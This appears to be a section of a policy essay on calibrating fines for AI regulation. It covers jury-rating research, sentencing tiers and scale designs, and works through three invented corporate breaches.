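The Commission's experience is also a warning against scoring every harm and adding up the points. It tried to design a system that counted all the harm an offender had done, but the proposals involved "quadratic roots" and other calculations that it thought too complex to work. Under the rules it adopted, amounts of stolen money are added together, but each further injury raises the sentence by less than the one before. Someone who injures ten people in a fight may deserve more punishment than someone who injures one, but not necessarily ten times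 as much.

That rule works better for matching fines to blame than for deterring harm. If a company can prevent ten equally bad injuries, the expected fine for all ten should be ten times the expected fine for one. Otherwise, the company will spend too little on preventing them.

### People agree about conduct but not about money

Two Alabama juries heard identical cases against BMW in the same court and before the same judge. One awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none, according to Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages: How Juries Decide*.

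Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, looked for the source of such differences. They paid 899 registered voters in Travis County, Texas, $35 each to read about customers who had sued companies over injuries, and asked them to assume that the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation. The ten basic cases came in 28 versions, which varied the size of the company and, for four of the cases, how badly the customer was hurt. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the same experiment for a legal audience.

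One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, from 0 to 6. Another used the same scale to rate how much the company should be punished. A third group chose an amount of punitive damages in dollars.

The researchers then simulated juries. For each version they drew 12 people's answers at random and took the median as the jury's verdict. They did this many times and checked how closely one set of verdicts on the 28 versions matched another. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship:

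| What the juries decided | Correlation between two sets of juries |
|---|---|
| How outrageous the behaviour was | 0.87 |
| How much to punish it | 0.89 |
| How many dollars to award | 0.42 |

In one case against a large company, the median award was $2 million, but the 95% range ran from $500,000 to $15 million. Yet when they rated punishment, men and women, richer and poorer people, and Black, white and Hispanic respondents ranked the cases in almost the same order, though women wanted slightly more punishment overall.

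Sunstein and colleagues attribute this to the dollar scale having no upper limit, unlike the 0-to-6 scale. Ratings also vary when psychologists let people describe the loudness of a sound with any number they like. One person might call two sounds 10 and 25, and another might call them 200 and 500. Both think the second sound is two and a half times as loud as the first, but nobody could tell that from a single rating. Laboratories solve this by fixing a number for a reference sound, but jurors have no reference award.

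### Ranking first and pricing later

The experiment suggests letting people rate the conduct and using a fixed formula to convert their ratings into money. The researchers tested this with a formula based on the whole sample's awards, and measured how far each simulated jury's award was from the sample's median award for that case. In the typical case, the error was more than twice as large when juries set the amount themselves as when the formula set it.

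An AI regulator could ask a large panel to rate 30 invented breaches, then set fines for only two of them. Suppose it sets a fine of €1 million for a breach rated 2 and €64 million for one rated 5. If each extra point multiplies the fine by the same factor, that factor is 4, and the fines for breaches rated 3 and 4 are €4 million and €16 million. Legislators who thought the fines too low could raise the two benchmarks without asking the panel to rate the breaches again.

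The panel should see the cases together. In the experiment, people who saw a case on its own tended to rate it near the middle of the scale. They were better at telling mild cases from serious ones when they could compare them.

Whoever sets the benchmarks needs to know how a given sum would affect a company. Ordinary people usually don't know this, which is a good reason to leave the benchmarks to experts. Judges could also set them, but Sunstein and colleagues point out that without guidelines judges would have the same trouble as jurors.

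Exxon, which was then contesting a huge punitive award over the Exxon Valdez spill, paid for the study. The participants read short descriptions of product cases and didn't discuss them, and people might agree less about discrimination cases. Discussion doesn't seem to make awards more consistent, though. In a later study by Kahneman and colleagues, more than 3,000 people deliberated in over 500 mock juries, and deliberation made large awards much larger and small ones smaller.

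The experiment also bears on whether luck should affect a penalty. A worse injury slightly raised the punishment people wanted and increased the average award by about 60%, though it didn't make the company's behaviour seem more outrageous. Those views are close to the English compromise, under which actual harm can move a case up a category.

Public ratings largely leave out deterrence, which a fine needs to take into account. Sunstein's *Outrage heuristic*, a later review of this research, describes people as "intuitive retributivists", who punish because they are outraged and give little thought to deterrence. Hidden bias in hiring software may cause little outrage but still need a large multiplier, because regulators rarely catch it. A panel can therefore help set the multipliers for severity and culpability, but the detection multiplier has to come from evidence about how many breaches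 go unnoticed.

### How many tiers

Once a regulator has ranked some cases, it has to decide how many tiers to divide them into. American federal courts use a table with 16 tiers of financial loss when sentencing people for fraud. A proposal in the Federal Register (2025) would have cut these to eight. Its four lowest thresholds, from $15,000 to $1.5 million, divided the people sentenced in 2024 into five roughly equal groups, and three higher thresholds subdivided the group with the largest losses.

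The Sentencing Commission hoped that fewer tiers would make it easier for courts to deal with losses close to a threshold. In 1987 it had defended many tiers for much the same reason, arguing that nobody would bother to dispute a small step. Both arguments are partly right, because halving the number of tiers leaves fewer thresholds to dispute but makes each one more important.

The size of each step determines how much the sentence increases. Six levels on the Commission's scale roughly double a sentence. A loss just over $95,000 added two levels in the old table, which lengthened the sentence by about 26%, and would have added four levels, or about 59%, in the proposed table.

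Steptoe's *The Inflation Adjustment* (2026) reports that the Commission didn't adopt the proposal. The Commission also put off a plan to treat "non-economic" harm, such as emotional trauma or loss of privacy, as a reason for a longer sentence. A scale for AI would have to include non-economic harm, because so many of the harms involve no financial loss.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised the thresholds for inflation. Prices had risen 36% since the last adjustment, but the Commission rounded the new figures, so the thresholds rose by between 33% and 58%. A regulator could avoid such uneven changes by expressing its tiers as multiples of one amount and adjusting only that amount.

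Financial losses are easy to divide into 16 tiers because courts can count them. An AI regulator would often struggle to distinguish 16 grades of psychological harm or catastrophic risk. Four or five tiers seem more realistic, though with fewer tiers the size of each step would matter more.

### Equal steps or tenfold steps

Harm from AI can range from one person's wasted afternoon to thousands of deaths. If each tier starts at ten times as many victims as the one below it, a breach that hurts ten people falls in a lower tier than one that hurts 90,000. Both would fall in the same tier if each tier covered another 100,000 victims.

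Nuclear regulators already use such a scale. The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. It also rates near misses, in which safety measures failed but nobody was hurt. Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* cautions against taking the tenfold steps literally, because only some of the criteria are logarithmic. The scale is meant to inform the public, and the IAEA warns against using it to compare safety between facilities or countries.

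If harm rises tenfold at each step, the fine doesn't have to. With seven tiers and a top fine of €600 million, these are three possible scales:

| Tier | Equal steps | Threefold steps | Tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €86 million | €0.8 million | €600 |
| 2 | €171 million | €2.5 million | €6,000 |
| 3 | €257 million | €7.4 million | €60,000 |
| 4 | €343 million | €22 million | €600,000 |
| 5 | €429 million | €67 million | €6 million |
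| 6 | €514 million | €200 million | €60 million |
| 7 | €600 million | €600 million | €600 million |

Equal steps are far too harsh at the bottom, where the fine for a trivial breach is €86 million. With tenfold steps, the fines in the lowest three tiers are too small to matter to a large company. Threefold steps give more usable amounts in every tier. However, a company that does ten times the harm then pays only three times as much, so the fine becomes a weaker deterrent as the harm grows.

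### Overlapping ranges

Giving each tier a range of multipliers reduces the jump in penalties at a threshold, provided that neighbouring ranges overlap. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2013 Guidelines Manual* (2013) uses overlapping ranges for American companies. A culpability score of 5 gives a multiplier between 1 and 2, and a score of 6 gives one between 1.2 and 2.4. With a base fine of €10 million, the ranges are €10 million to €20 million and €12 million to €24 million. A judge who thinks €15 million is right can impose it under either score, so the lawyers have less reason to argue over whether the score is 5 or 6.

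Without overlap, as in the EPA's hazardous-waste grid, a dispute over whether a potential for harm is moderate or major always affects the penalty.

If the ranges overlap too much, the tiers have little effect on the penalty. Under the American table, a company with a score of 5 could pay twice its base fine while one with a score of 9 paid only 1.8 times its base fine. The judge's choice within the range can therefore outweigh a four-point difference in culpability. Letting each range overlap only with those of adjacent tiers would avoid this.

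### Three invented cases

A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of 3%, or €600 million. Suppose it commits one of these breaches:

- Its hiring tool wrongly rejects 200,000 people, who lose an estimated €500 each.
- Its chatbot has 50 million users and lacks a required safeguard for people in crisis. Three users have died, and the company disputes that the chatbot was to blame.
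- It releases a new model without a required safety test. Nobody is known to have come to harm.

A regulator could score these cases with a severity matrix, with percentage bands, or by dividing the harm by the chance of punishment. The EPA's grid can serve as a model for the matrix. Its top cell reached the statutory maximum in 2003, so a regulator can express each cell as a share of that maximum. A moderate potential for harm with a moderate deviation gives 20–32% of the maximum, and a major potential with a major deviation gives 80–100%. The EPA designed the grid for much smaller penalties, so using it here is an assumption.

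The other assumptions are:

| | Hiring tool | Chatbot | Untested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for harm | Moderate | Major | Major |
| Deviation from the rule | Moderate (an incomplete bias test) | Major (no safeguard) | Major (no test) |
| Percentage band | Medium (10–20%) | High (20–100%) | Medium (10–20%) |
| Harm | 200,000 × €500 = €100 million | 3 deaths × ⅓ chance that the breach caused each × €12 million = €12 million | 1 in 10,000 chance of a €100 billion catastrophe = €10 million |
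| Chance of punishment | 25% | 50% | 80% |

The €12 million figure for a death is close to the US government's value of a statistical life. The untested model is in the medium band by analogy with the EDPB's hospital example, where many patients could have been affected but few were. The chances of punishment and of a catastrophe are guesses.

These are the resulting starting amounts:

| | Severity matrix | Percentage bands | Harm ÷ chance of punishment |
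|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | €120–192 million | €60–120 million | €400 million |
| Chatbot | €480–600 million | €120–600 million | €24 million |
| Untested model | €480–600 million | €60–120 million | €12.5 million |

The chatbot ranks level with or above the untested model under every method. The hiring tool, by contrast, comes last in the matrix, ties with the untested model in the bands, and comes first by a wide margin when the regulator prices the harm.

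The reason is that a matrix grades how bad the worst outcome could be, and death outranks a lost job opportunity however many people lose one. Pricing adds up the €500 losses, and the total is the same as the price of about eight deaths. Whether 200,000 wrongful rejections are as bad as eight deaths is a moral question that a public panel could help answer.

### Which input matters most

For the hiring tool, the most important input is the chance of punishment. If regulators catch only 2% of such breaches, the fine needed to match the harm rises from €400 million to €5 billion, but the legal maximum is €600 million. Below a chance of about 17%, even that maximum is too small. The percentage bands fall short even at a 25% chance, because a fine of €60 million to €120 million then costs the company only €15 million to €30 million on average, for a breach that does €100 million of harm.

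For the chatbot, the result depends on which deaths the regulator counts. If the breach caused none of the three deaths, the priced harm is zero, and if it caused all of them, the fine is €72 million. But suppose the missing safeguard raised each user's risk of death by one in a million, an increase too small to detect from three disputed cases. Among 50 million users, that is 50 deaths, or €600 million of harm, and the fine would be €1.2 billion before the maximum applied.

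The estimate for the untested model is the least reliable. The fine is €12.5 million if the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, €125 million if the chance is 1 in 1,000, and zero if only actual harm counts.

The matrix produces much steadier fines. If the regulator graded the untested model's potential for harm as moderate, the range would fall to €192–264 million, which is less than half the original but far less than a tenfold change. This makes the fine more predictable but doesn't improve the estimate of the danger, and two models with very different risks could both count as "major".

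Turnover has the opposite effect. If the company's turnover were €1 billion, the maximum would be €30 million, and every amount in the matrix and the bands would be a twentieth as large. The starting penalty for the hiring tool would be €3 million to €9.6 million under those two methods, although the tool had cost applicants €100 million. Pricing the harm would at least show how far the penalty fell short of it, even if the law didn't let the regulator collect the difference.

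So a regulator could use a matrix or bands for most cases and check the resulting fine against the estimated harm in money whenever it has a decent estimate. The check shows that the hiring tool's fine should be higher, and that the regulator needs better evidence about the chatbot's other 50 million users before it can defend a fine near the maximum.

The fine for the untested model needs a different check, because its purpose is to make companies run the test. If the test costs €5 million and the regulator catches 80% of companies that skip it, any fine above €6.25 million makes testing cheaper, on average, than skipping it. The matrix starts at €480 million, about 77 times as much. That may be hard to justify as proportionate, and it leaves little room for a higher fine if the company knew the model was dangerous.

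American sentencing rules for technical offences, such as failing to keep a record of toxic waste, offer a better pattern. The U.S. Sentencing Commission explains that such an offence typically starts at a low level, which rises if the failure caused harm or made it likely. If the offender was hiding a more serious offence, the paperwork failure counts as seriously as that offence. An AI regulator could start with a fine somewhat above €6.25 million and order the company to run the missing test. If the test found that the model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon, the regulator could move the case to the top tier.
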